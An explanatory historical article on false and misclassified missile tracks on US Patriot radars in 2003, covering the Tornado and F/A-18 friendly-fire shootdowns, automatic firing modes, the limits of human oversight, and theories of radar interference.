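# Phantom missile tracks on Patriot radars in the 2003 Iraq war

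## How did a Patriot battery decide whether to fire in 2003?

On 2 April 2003, two weeks into the US-led invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that the system had reported a ballistic missile where none existed. Writers on automated weapons still cite the case because Patriot was one of the first US weapons that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight.

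Patriot is the Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. According to *Patriot*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Army activated the first battalion in 1982 to fight aircraft, and in 1988 deployed the first version that could engage tactical ballistic missiles. These missiles burn their rocket motors only at the start of the flight, then coast along an arc to the target. The best-known example is the Scud, which Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. By 2003, tactical ballistic missiles had become Patriot's main target.

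### The battery and its crew

A battery is the smallest Patriot unit that can fight alone. It has one radar, one control van (the Engagement Control Station), a power plant, radio masts and typically six to eight launchers. About 90 soldiers run it, but during a fight only the van has a crew, which controls the radar and launchers remotely.

The radar searches the sky, tracks targets and guides the battery's missiles. Its fixed antenna steers the beam electronically across one sector, so planners have to point each battery at the expected threat. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a manual chapter from about 2000, lists two loads for each launcher: four PAC-2 missiles, which explode near the target, or 16 of the newer PAC-3s, which destroy it by direct impact. The PAC-3, first used in combat in the 2003 war, also carries its own radar seeker for the last part of the flight.

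Two people sit at the van's two consoles, and a third soldier handles communications. The tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a unit may fire. The tactical control assistant executes the launch command. In heavy action, both operators have the same display up and confirm targets together, according to Tim Carey of Raytheon, the prime contractor, in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, published three weeks after the F/A-18 was lost. The second operator can catch a slip of the hand or a symbol that the first one missed, but adds no independent evidence that the computer's picture is correct, because both rely on that picture.

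Better information had to come from outside the battery's van, chiefly from the battalion command post (the Information and Coordination Central). In this similar van, a tactical director and an assistant direct up to six batteries and compare their tracks. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) set a maximum spacing of 20 kilometres between batteries on missile defence. At that distance, radars pointing the same way should often detect the same real missile, so the command post can check one battery's report against another's. The battalion was under an Army brigade, and above the brigade was the Air Force, which held operational control over Patriot units.

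Under the 1997 doctrine, units were to expect tight central control of their fire whenever friendly aircraft dominated the sky, to prevent fratricide (attacks on one's own or allied forces). The doctrine also described "management by exception", in which controllers step in to stop prohibited shots instead of ordering each shot. This requires controllers to see what a battery is about to do and reach it in time, and in Iraq they often could not count on either. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, concluded that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and that in some cases even its link to the battalion was weak.

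### From radar echo to launch

When an object enters the radar's sector, the radar picks up an echo, and the computer in the van directs the beam to collect more. The computer uses successive echoes to build a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position, speed and type. Every later step uses the track, and the crew sees only a symbol and some numbers rather than the object itself.

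The computer then classifies the track by how the object flies. A ballistic missile moves very fast along an arc. An aircraft is slower and can turn or level off. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, heads for the battery itself. Giving a real object the wrong type is called misclassification. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that Patriot should have been able to tell fairly slow planes from fast rockets. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, reports that a series of operational tests had already exposed classification errors and that later software upgrades did not fully address them.

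The radar set next checks whose object it is by sending a coded radio query, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), to which a friendly aircraft's transponder returns a coded reply. The system marks the track as friendly, hostile or unknown. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because a transponder can be broken or switched off by mistake. The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV, the encrypted military form of IFF, "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises.

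IFF silence is even less useful when a track is labeled a ballistic missile. Ballistic missiles carry no transponders, so a real missile and an empty patch of sky would both give no reply.

The track now appears on both consoles as an icon moving across a digital map, and the computer ranks the targets by priority. The crew is then supposed to consider warnings from the battalion command post, the wider tactical situation and the rules of engagement, which the radar cannot supply. If the decision is to fire, the computer sends a launch command to a selected launcher by radio or fibre-optic cable. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes an automatic countdown after this command, during which the launcher loads guidance data into the missile's memory. After launch, the radar picks up the missile and the computer steers it towards the target.

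### Who pulls the trigger

Patriot has two firing modes, which use the same radar data and classification logic. In semi-automatic mode the system detects, classifies and ranks targets but will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode it fires on any qualifying track unless a human stops it, so if the operator hesitates, the missile launches. The CSIS profile's description of Patriot as nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision needing a human, fits only semi-automatic mode.

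In automatic mode, the operator monitors the system and steps in when needed, a role known as supervisory control. Hawley considers Patriot badly designed for this role because the automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence the engagement logic as it ran. US rules required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, developers and users treated the requirement as met by little more than a person sitting at the console.

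A crew could also set the mode by type of threat. Hawley says the batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which applied automatic fire to ballistic missiles in particular. With separate settings, the computer's label for a track, its least certain judgement, also determined whether a human had to approve the shot. A track wrongly labelled as a ballistic missile would go straight to automatic fire, with no operator checking the label, while one wrongly labelled as an aircraft would wait for approval.

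The launchers provided another control. In standby a launcher cannot fire; in operate, which some accounts call "ready", it can. After a Patriot shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, batteries began keeping their launchers in standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Hawley infers that commanders wanted a second look before any shot. But if someone moves a launcher to operate while a qualifying track is still live, the system fires at once, so an order to ready the launchers can trigger a launch. This combination of automatic mode and standby launchers was in place when the F/A-18 was lost.

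An operator could still abort a missile after launch, but had to recognise that the track was wrong before the missile reached its target.

### A mode built for nuclear war

By Hawley's account, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational US anti-ballistic-missile system, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and once asked one of the contractor's systems engineers where the engagement logic had come from. The engineer replied that the company had adapted it from Safeguard. The story rests on Hawley's memory of one conversation, but it would explain why an aircraft defence system of that period had an automatic mode.

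Safeguard was built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once it had permission to start, its computer ran the engagement. There was little else at that altitude to hit by mistake, and a country under nuclear attack would accept a great deal of risk. Patriot works in the lower atmosphere, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar returns. Hawley's early studies found Patriot's algorithms too "brittle" for use against ordinary air threats, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or unclear situations.

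Some in the Army nevertheless wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to operate. But Hawley writes that the initial guidance, when Patriot entered service in 1984, was not to use it. That prohibition seems to have been loose in practice or short-lived, since the 1987 manual leaves the choice of mode to standing operating procedures.

In 1991, semi-automatic mode proved too slow against Scud ballistic missiles, so crews switched to automatic. How well that worked is still disputed. The Army first claimed 45 intercepts out of 47 Scuds targeted, then cut the figure to 24 warheads destroyed. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional review of the evidence, told the Los Angeles Times that the best data supported between zero and four. Anecdotal reports also described near misses with friendly aircraft, which Hawley attributes to classification and identification errors in automatic mode.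 The Army still saw the war as a vindication and kept automatic engagement.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The main argument for automating missile defence is that crews have little time to decide. In the Tornado incident, where the system misclassified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, the crew had less than ten seconds, according to Hawley. That is enough time for two people to read a display, but hardly enough to question it, call the battalion and wait for an answer. If an enemy fires many missiles at once, operators who approve each shot may also fall behind. Despite his criticisms, Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against such an attack.

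For the 2003 Iraq war, the coalition deployed up to 40 US Patriot fire units and 22 from four partner nations, according to the Defense Science Board, which elsewhere rounds the total to 60. (The Los Angeles Times reported about 50 batteries at the time.) Over 30 days, these units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. The missiles were slower than many that Patriot might face, but crews still had to work quickly because the missiles were short-range and commanders wanted to intercept them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

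Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1 and estimated that Patriot radars had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. Even if the software made a dangerous error only once in a million observations, five million observations would produce five errors in a month, in a war with nine real targets. Patriot's operating philosophy was "largely automatic" and relied on operators trained to trust the software. The board called it a poor match for these conditions, though it would have suited a heavy missile attack.

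Patriot's job in the war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Because it had no assigned air defence role and no Iraqi aircraft flew, a battery had no reason to fire at a track correctly labelled as an aircraft. In both fatal cases, the track was labelled as a missile: an anti-radiation missile for the Tornado and a ballistic missile for the F/A-18. The origin of the ballistic missile label is not entirely clear, because Hawley gave two different accounts. In 2007 Hawley described the F/A-18 as an aircraft that the system had misclassified, but in 2017 Hawley described a false track, with nothing where the radar showed a missile.

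## What were the phantom tracks, and did radar interference cause them?

Hawley's two descriptions, a mislabelled aircraft and a missile that was not there, match two kinds of error that Patriot crews saw in Kuwait. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion in early 2003, described both to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. Some of the missiles on the screens were friendly aircraft with the wrong label. Others, he said, "didn't exist at all in time and space" (quoted in Military.com's *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?*). A track with no real object at the place shown is a phantom track, which the Army called "spurious". Riggs writes in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that phantom tracks were the more common error.

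### False missiles before the invasion

The earliest known false missile tracks appeared in Jordan, where one battery had trouble with them before the invasion. This account comes from an internal Army lessons-learned briefing that the Army posted on the Fort Bliss website by mistake. John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, found it there in November 2003 and copied it before the Army took it down. According to the passage Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and sharing the experience could have "minimized" the problem.

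A second U.S. Army document, the information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (19 September 2003), offers similar evidence. It lists a failure to share "anomalies" between Patriot locations and names Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan, but does not describe the anomalies. Both documents date from about six months after the invasion and may draw on the same after-action reports, so they are probably not independent.

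In Kuwait, Riggs joined the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery. Soon after the television crew reached Camp Virginia, soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. If they were right, the symbol was a misclassified aircraft, not a phantom. Riggs does not explain how the Raytheon employee knew. The rules for embedded reporters kept the story off the air at the time.

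More false missiles followed. Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen anything like them before Kuwait. One of the battalion's officers wrote daily reports on the problem and told Riggs that the reports went to higher command. The battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, confronted a Raytheon representative and demanded to know what was wrong. Raytheon's trainer on the site said in briefings that he could not get the system to reproduce the tracks for training. This is at most weak evidence for interference. A fault inside one battery's computer should be easier to recreate than one that needs a second radar and a passing aircraft, but the trainer was trying to build a lesson and may never have looked for the cause.

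Riggs puts the number of false tracks in the hundreds but doesn't say who counted them. The false tracks also made some crews doubt real missiles. After a battery shot down the first Iraqi missile over Kuwait on 20 March, a soldier from the control van admitted wondering at first whether it was real. Riggs's Army sources say the false tracks were still appearing on 3 April, the day after the F/A-18 was lost.

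### The Army's explanation

The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which was responsible for protecting US ground forces from air and missile attack, put at least part of the blame on interference. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* summarises the command's written history of the campaign, which describes a condition the command called "cluttered cyberspace". So much electronic equipment was running at once that signals interfered with each other and confused both radars and communications. The command thought this could have contributed to the loss of the US fighter. Its briefing on the war linked the dense battlespace to interference, spurious tracks and trouble with IFF.

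Another Army briefing, from the service's lessons-learned centre, supports the IFF part. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), aircraft transponders in earlier tests and exercises had received so many electronic queries that they overloaded and jammed. This shows how crowding can block a true signal. But to cause a phantom track, interference has to produce a false signal steadily enough for the computer to build a track.

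The 32nd Command also recommended an analysis of electromagnetic interference on the battlefield, along with new tactics that would work in Korea, where US forces had Patriots too. Since the command was still asking for this analysis, it had presumably not determined what caused the phantom tracks.

The position of the batteries may have made things worse. Those that followed the ground forces north stood in a line along the main highway to Baghdad rather than spread out over an area, and their radars may have overlapped and interfered. Some overlap was normal, since the 1997 doctrine already kept batteries close together, but the number of radars in 2003 was unusual, as was how little planning had gone into combining them. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing “Fratricide”* (2005), Pike says the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together and near other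 radars. In its information paper, the Army likewise complains that units fitted their defences together with those of other Patriot battalions, US and allied, "on the fly".

The sightings in Jordan and at Camp Virginia came before anyone had driven up the highway, so the highway cannot explain them. If interference also caused those tracks, it did not require the highway layout.

### How one radar could create a ghost for another

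In a set of slides titled *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had exposed Patriot's poor record in the 1991 war, proposed how radar interference might cause phantom tracks. His explanation depends on how a radar measures distance. The radar sends out a pulse, times the echo, multiplies the time by the speed of light and halves the result, because the pulse has travelled out and back. The calculated distance is correct only if the echo comes from the radar's own pulse.

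Suppose two similar radars, A and B, are operating in the same mode and tracking the same aircraft. A's pulse bounces off the aircraft and returns, giving the correct range. B's pulse also hits the aircraft, and some of it scatters towards A, arriving slightly later than A's own echo. If A processes this signal as an echo of its own pulse, it will register a second object farther away. The signal still comes from the direction of the aircraft, so only the distance is wrong, and the false object appears beyond the aircraft on a straight line from A. Since that line slopes upwards, the false object also appears higher than the aircraft.

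Postol writes the extra path as dL = c·dt + dR, where c is the speed of light, dt is how much later B sent its pulse, and dR is how much farther B is from the aircraft than A is. The ghost appears dL/2 beyond the aircraft.

In Postol's example, the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, and the radar halves this distance to get 15 kilometres of false range. An aircraft 20 kilometres away at an altitude of 10 kilometres would then produce a ghost 35 kilometres away. The ghost's altitude would increase in the same proportion, to 17.5 kilometres, which is higher than most aircraft fly. Postol compares the effect to a repeater jammer, a device that deliberately sends a radar's pulse back late to create false targets.

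For this to happen, both radars have to illuminate the same aircraft. Postol estimated where the batteries stood and mapped their radar coverage, assuming that a radar searches no lower than three degrees above the horizon. With that limit, a radar can detect an aircraft at 30,000 feet from roughly 150 kilometres away. Two batteries a few tens of kilometres apart and pointing the same way would illuminate many of the same aircraft.

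### Would the ghost fly like a missile?

Patriot's computer classifies a track by how it moves, so a ghost would have to move like a missile to be classified as one. Postol argues that for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a ballistic missile. One slide compares the ghost of an aircraft flying at Mach 0.85, about the speed of an airliner, with the path of the Al Samoud and Al Fatah, two short-range Iraqi missiles.

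With a fixed delay, it is harder for an aircraft's ghost to match a missile than the slide suggests. The delay adds 15 kilometres to the range, but the ghost still approaches the radar at the same speed as the aircraft. Movement across the radar's line of sight is magnified because the ghost is farther out along the same line. In the example, the factor is 35 divided by 20, or 1.75, so an aircraft at Mach 0.85 gives a ghost at Mach 1.5 at most. Riggs puts the Iraqi missiles at up to Mach 3. The ghost of an aircraft flying level towards the radar would also climb as it came closer, whereas a missile aimed at the battery should be falling.

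There are two ways around this. One is a different geometry. A ghost four times as far away as the aircraft can cross the sky up to four times as fast, and it will descend if the aircraft is flying away. The other is a changing delay. As the delay shrinks, the ghost moves down the line of sight towards the battery, losing height as it approaches, much as an incoming missile would. A delay that shrinks by only about three millionths of a second every second adds some 500 metres per second to the ghost's approach speed. The delay would drift in this way if two radars sent pulses at slightly different rates.

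But a single late pulse makes only one false echo. To sustain a track, B's pulses would have to keep reaching A on a frequency A was tuned to, with a delay that stayed steady or changed smoothly. The slides, which their title fairly calls an "informed guess," show that a convincing ghost is physically possible. They don't show how often one would occur, because Postol gives no pulse timings for the Patriot radar.

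### How strong is the case for interference?

The idea fits several of the reports from Kuwait. It explains why crews saw phantom missiles when the sky was full of friendly aircraft, since each ghost needs a real aircraft to reflect the pulse. It might also explain why people who saw the same screens disagreed about what they showed. Because the ghost appears in the same direction as the aircraft, one person could describe a false track and another could describe an aircraft that the system mistook for a missile. Postol suggested to MIT Technology Review that false targets may have become correlated with real aircraft nearby, which would make the two even harder to tell apart. Hawley's two accounts of the F/A-18 may therefore differ less than they seem to.

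Riggs's sources also say that false tracks continued after the war in training exercises at Fort Bliss, the Texas base from which the battalion had deployed. This counts against any explanation that requires the crowded conditions of an invasion. Interference between neighbouring Patriot radars or a software fault could each have caused false tracks in Texas as well as in Iraq.

The main alternative to radar interference is a software fault. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, called software Patriot's weak point. Pike gave Riggs another explanation, in which every radar reported its own track and the volume of data confused the computer. That would be a failure to match tracks and would not involve stray pulses. Faulty hardware could also explain the early sightings, because Patriot radars regularly malfunctioned in the harsh conditions until two days before the invasion, according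 to the Arms Control Association. It is a poor explanation for false tracks in April, because Raytheon's engineers had got the systems working by then.

The track that led to the F/A-18's loss is harder to explain by Postol's mechanism than phantom tracks in general. US Central Command, which ran the war, released a summary of its investigation in December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre all believed they were seeing the same missile. In Postol's geometry, each radar's ghost lies on that radar's own line through the aircraft, and those lines spread apart beyond the aircraft. If two batteries were 20 kilometres apart, each 20 kilometres from the aircraft, and each ghost appeared 15 kilometres beyond it, the ghosts would be 15 kilometres from each other. A careful comparison should have exposed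 that gap. It is unclear whether anyone could have made the comparison in the seconds available, and the Defense Science Board had a low opinion of how well the air defence network matched tracks from different sensors.

Official publications do not settle the question. Central Command's summary does not explain why a plane looked like a missile. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Its public summary does not mention interference or false tracks, and neither do the titles of the briefings the board heard, although one was an "additional assessment" of the F/A-18 incident. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) refers to an "extremely dense and complex battlefield" and lists software changes to improve how Patriot identifies, classifies and correlates objects. That suggests the Army saw a software problem worth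 fixing, but software changes could also reduce the effects of interference, for example by rejecting late pulses.

Little can be inferred from the silence. If nearby radars could make Patriot display missiles that were not there, an enemy might be able to do the same with a jammer, so the Army would have good reason to keep the details secret. The classified reports may not contain a firm answer either. Riggs found that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders had been working, and the board acknowledged that it often had too little data to establish exact causes.

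The 32nd Command's view makes interference a credible cause of at least some of the phantom tracks. The evidence that Patriot radars interfered with each other is much weaker, and it is weaker still for the track of 2 April.

### Who knew about the tracks before 2 April?

The phantom tracks may have been largely unknown to the system's testers before a pilot was killed. The pre-war tests that Hawley cites exposed a different fault, misclassification, and the ghosts were new to the soldiers in Kuwait. One hint that the problem was older comes from a class presentation at MIT by Bertuccelli (2004), which attributes Patriot accidents to "ghosting", or fictitious targets on operators' displays, and puts the year 1991 beside it without giving details.

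By April 2003, many people in the theatre knew about the problem. The battery in Jordan had seen it, and so had the 5th Battalion, whose Echo Battery fired on the F/A-18. That battalion had been reporting it up the chain of command since before the invasion, and Raytheon's staff on the site knew about it too. But the information did not spread to other Patriot units or to the aircrews flying over them. According to the pilot's father, Dennis White, the only warning his son and the other pilots received was the news that a Patriot had shot down the British Tornado.

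Knowing about the phantom tracks might not have helped Echo Battery's crew. Riggs's sources say the symbol on the crew's screens that night looked highly credible and unlike any false track they had seen.

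## How did a false track lead to the shooting down of an F/A-18?

Ten days before Echo Battery fired on the F/A-18, another Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait. The computer had misclassified a real aircraft, and no phantom track was involved. Patriot units then took a precaution against another such accident, but it failed on 2 April.

### The Tornado and the F-16

The most detailed public account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The ministry's *Operations in Iraq* names the crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. They were returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun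 to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when the missile hit. This was at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March in Kuwait, but many official documents give the date as 22 March because they use Greenwich time.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. An IFF query brought no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, so they were very broad, and a jet descending towards its base met them.

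IFF failed on both the Tornado and the battery. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 query but lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

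The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, much longer than Hawley's ten seconds. The board's figure has better support, given the evidence it had, though Hawley may have been counting only the last part of the engagement. The extra time matters because the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change. But FlightGlobal reports that these newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

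US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the classification criteria and the rules of engagement had also contributed. This explanation is more convincing because a broken transponder can leave an aircraft unidentified but cannot by itself make it look like a missile.

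About a day after the Tornado's loss, a US F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery. The pilot believed the battery's radar had targeted the plane, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy surface-to-air missile system.

### The precaution

Hawley's accounts differ slightly on when Patriot units began keeping their launchers in standby. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley wrote that some units adopted this practice after both shootdowns, but the 2017 account places it between them. The 2017 version fits the events of 2 April better, because Central Command and Riggs both describe an order that changed the launchers' status just before the missiles were fired.

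The precaution gave extra time, but it was safe only as long as everyone who could order a change in launcher status remembered that the batteries were still in automatic mode.

### The night of 2 April

Just after midnight, White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad, flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Below them, Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it drove north. Prewar intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks by missiles with chemical warheads in this area, so the Patriot crews had reason to expect a real missile.

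Much of the detail about what happened inside the vans comes from Riggs, whose team had already left Echo Battery and who relied on unnamed sources. Those sources were not always right. Riggs reports in one place that the Tornado appeared on radar as a cruise missile and in another as a ballistic missile, and the RAF board contradicts both. Central Command's summary is shorter but supports the main steps of the account.

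The sequence began at a battery farther from the front than Echo. Its crew identified an incoming Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, where the staff designated the track as a missile, according to The Washington Post. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also detected a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The second battery was evidently Echo, since Riggs's sources say that Echo's display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position. The symbol on the display also indicated that several batteries were tracking the same missile.

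Central Command wrote that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. They had less reason for confidence than they thought, because the command post was comparing tracks from radars of the same type, with the same classification logic, and one kind of error could affect them all. Echo's crew also made their judgement after the command post had accepted the track as a missile.

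An AWACS aircraft, which carries a long-range surveillance radar, was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly, but that information did not reach the Patriot operators. The AWACS detail comes from an August 2003 Navy letter that Raytheon cited when White's widow sued the company. Stearns (2008), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, lists it among Raytheon's arguments, along with the military's decision not to integrate Patriot with AWACS and the rest of the air defence system.

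The battalion did not need permission from higher command to fire. With the predicted impact seconds away, the tactical director at the command post gave an order that Hawley quotes as "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare for a shot, and either did not know that the batteries were set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles or forgot under pressure. When a launcher became ready, the false track still qualified as a target, and the system launched two missiles.

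The same order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the launcher's status was the only thing still preventing a shot, so changing it caused the system to fire. Riggs writes that the order "cocked the gun", but this understates its effect, because no one had to do anything more for the missile to launch.

Central Command may have seen the order differently. The Washington Post reports that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News quotes the summary, in which the command post ordered the battery "to launch status" and two missiles then launched. That wording fits Hawley's account of the mechanics. But according to the summary, the staff had to launch an interceptor quickly, which suggests that they meant to shoot. If they believed a missile was seconds from impact, the director might have ordered the shot a moment later anyway.

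White saw the launch as two white flashes in his night-vision equipment, reported it by radio and tried to evade the missiles. They destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds, according to his father, who heard this from Navy officials. In Echo's van, the display indicated that the ballistic missile had been destroyed, and the crew were euphoric. Searchers recovered White's body from a lake west of Karbala on 12 April. Early reports conflicted over whether Iraqi or friendly fire was to blame. Later that month, CBS News reported that Central Command had said a Patriot probably hit the jet.

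### Where was the missile track?

Everyone agrees that there was no ballistic missile, but they disagree about what the radar was tracking. According to Central Command's summary and Hawley's earlier version, which Hawley repeated in 2011, it was tracking the F/A-18 and mislabelled it as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's 2017 version, interference produced the false track, and the PAC-3 missile flew towards it, switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. In Postol's explanation, which falls between these accounts, a reflection from the jet created a ghost some distance beyond it.

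Hawley does not explain the change. New access to documents is probably not the reason, because Hawley's team had read documents from the boards of inquiry in 2004, before any of these versions appeared. Stearns's ruling gives the 2017 version some support. It refers to the Army's conclusion that an "electromagnetic anomaly" affected the battery's performance, which is the clearest sign that the Army blamed interference for this shootdown. However, interference could have created a false object or distorted the track of a real one, so the ruling does not establish which happened.

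The agreement between the batteries favours a mislabelled aircraft, because both radars would have placed a real aircraft at the same point. Postol's ghosts would usually appear at different points on the two radars, and an unrelated false track would need some further reason to appear on both. But the agreement is not conclusive, because the network was poor at matching tracks.

If the system mislabelled the aircraft, the seekers' behaviour is also easy to explain. The ground radar would have guided the missiles to the jet, and their seekers would have detected it near the predicted position. If the target was a phantom unconnected with the jet, White must have happened to fly close to the predicted interception point. Postol's geometry would make the encounter less of a coincidence. The ghost would lie in the same direction as the jet, and the interceptors would aim for a point on the supposed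 missile's path towards the battery, which could bring them near the real aircraft. Nobody can work out how near without the positions of the jet, the launchers and the track.

Other details suggest that the track moved with White's jet. The Navy letter faults the command post for failing to recognise that the target was taking evasive action, which makes sense only if the track followed the jet's manoeuvres. The track also seems to have ended when the jet was shot down, though the computer might have registered a kill because the interceptors hit something. Riggs's sources mention a second target on the command post's display, marked unknown, and indicate that this was the other F/A-18. The ballistic missile symbol would then have represented White's aircraft. If the display had shown a phantom as well as both jets, there would have been a third symbol, which Riggs's sources may have left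 out.

The weakness of the misclassification account is that a level, fairly slow jet should not produce a track that looks like a ballistic missile, still less one with a launch point and an impact point. For the computer to misclassify the jet, something must have badly distorted its estimate of the jet's motion. Interference could have done this by mixing false echoes with real ones, which would make the Army's "anomaly" compatible with a misclassified aircraft. A ghost formed from the jet's own reflection would also fit most of the details. A phantom that had nothing to do with the jet until the seeker found the jet is the hardest to reconcile with those details.

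A recording of the track would probably settle the question by showing whether the symbol was on the jet or some miles away. However, the battalion's data recorders were out of order, so investigators had to rely largely on the operators' memories for the position of the supposed missile. They could still get the jet's position from other sensors, such as AWACS.

The choice between the accounts also affects how much blame the operators deserve. Under ideal conditions, an operator could have pressed a tab to display more data, including whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The missiles launched before anyone had checked. Raytheon argued that failing to check violated the air commander's instructions. The check might have saved White if the track was a mislabeled jet whose speed was measured correctly, but if the track really moved like a missile, it would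 have strengthened the operators' mistaken belief that they were facing one.

It is similarly unclear whether White's IFF transponder was on. Raytheon, citing the Navy letter, raised the possibility that White had not switched it on, but as the defendant, the company had an interest in spreading the blame. AWACS had also identified the jet as friendly. An IFF reply might have corrected the label on a real aircraft, but it would not have removed a phantom track elsewhere in the sky.

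### Blame and the fratricide rate

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement, according to Hawley. The board thought that enough evidence had been available after the launch to justify stopping it. A "hold fire" order makes Patriot missiles destroy themselves in flight. Operators could have given one at any time before interception, according to the Navy letter. But the missiles hit less than ten seconds after White saw them. In that time, someone would have had to notice the target's evasive turn, realise that a ballistic missile would not make one, and give the order.

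Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning a case of hindsight bias, arguing that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, although the command had found in its own summary that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. The board could still have recommended a reprimand, because senior officers can reject a board's recommendation. General John Abizaid, who led Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings, but the spokeswoman did not know its outcome. White's father told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

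White's widow sued Raytheon, and a trial might have revealed more about the accident. She accused the company of selling a system that it knew could mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. Raytheon replied that the Army had known and accepted the system's limits, and had concluded that its operators could have prevented the accident by following procedure. The Secretary of the Army then claimed the state secrets privilege over Patriot's identification software, its vulnerabilities and the battery's orders. Judge Richard Stearns accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but he dismissed the suit in December 2008 because he saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without the secret material.

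Patriot's fratricide rate depends on what is counted. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, which gives a rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board also counts the F-16's attack on the Patriot radar as fratricide. Adding that attack to both totals gives three out of 12, or 25%. Hawley's figure is better for judging Patriot's decisions to fire, because in the F-16 incident the battery was the victim. The two shootdowns come to about one per 20,000 sorties, out of the coalition's total of 41,000.

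### New limits on firing

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to engage targets, even in self-defence. They could then fire only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically approved a shot. Hawley does not date the change, but it may have taken a day or more to reach the batteries. Riggs's sources say that Echo still had authority to fire on 3 April, when it lost contact with the command post while its display showed 15 ballistic missile symbols.

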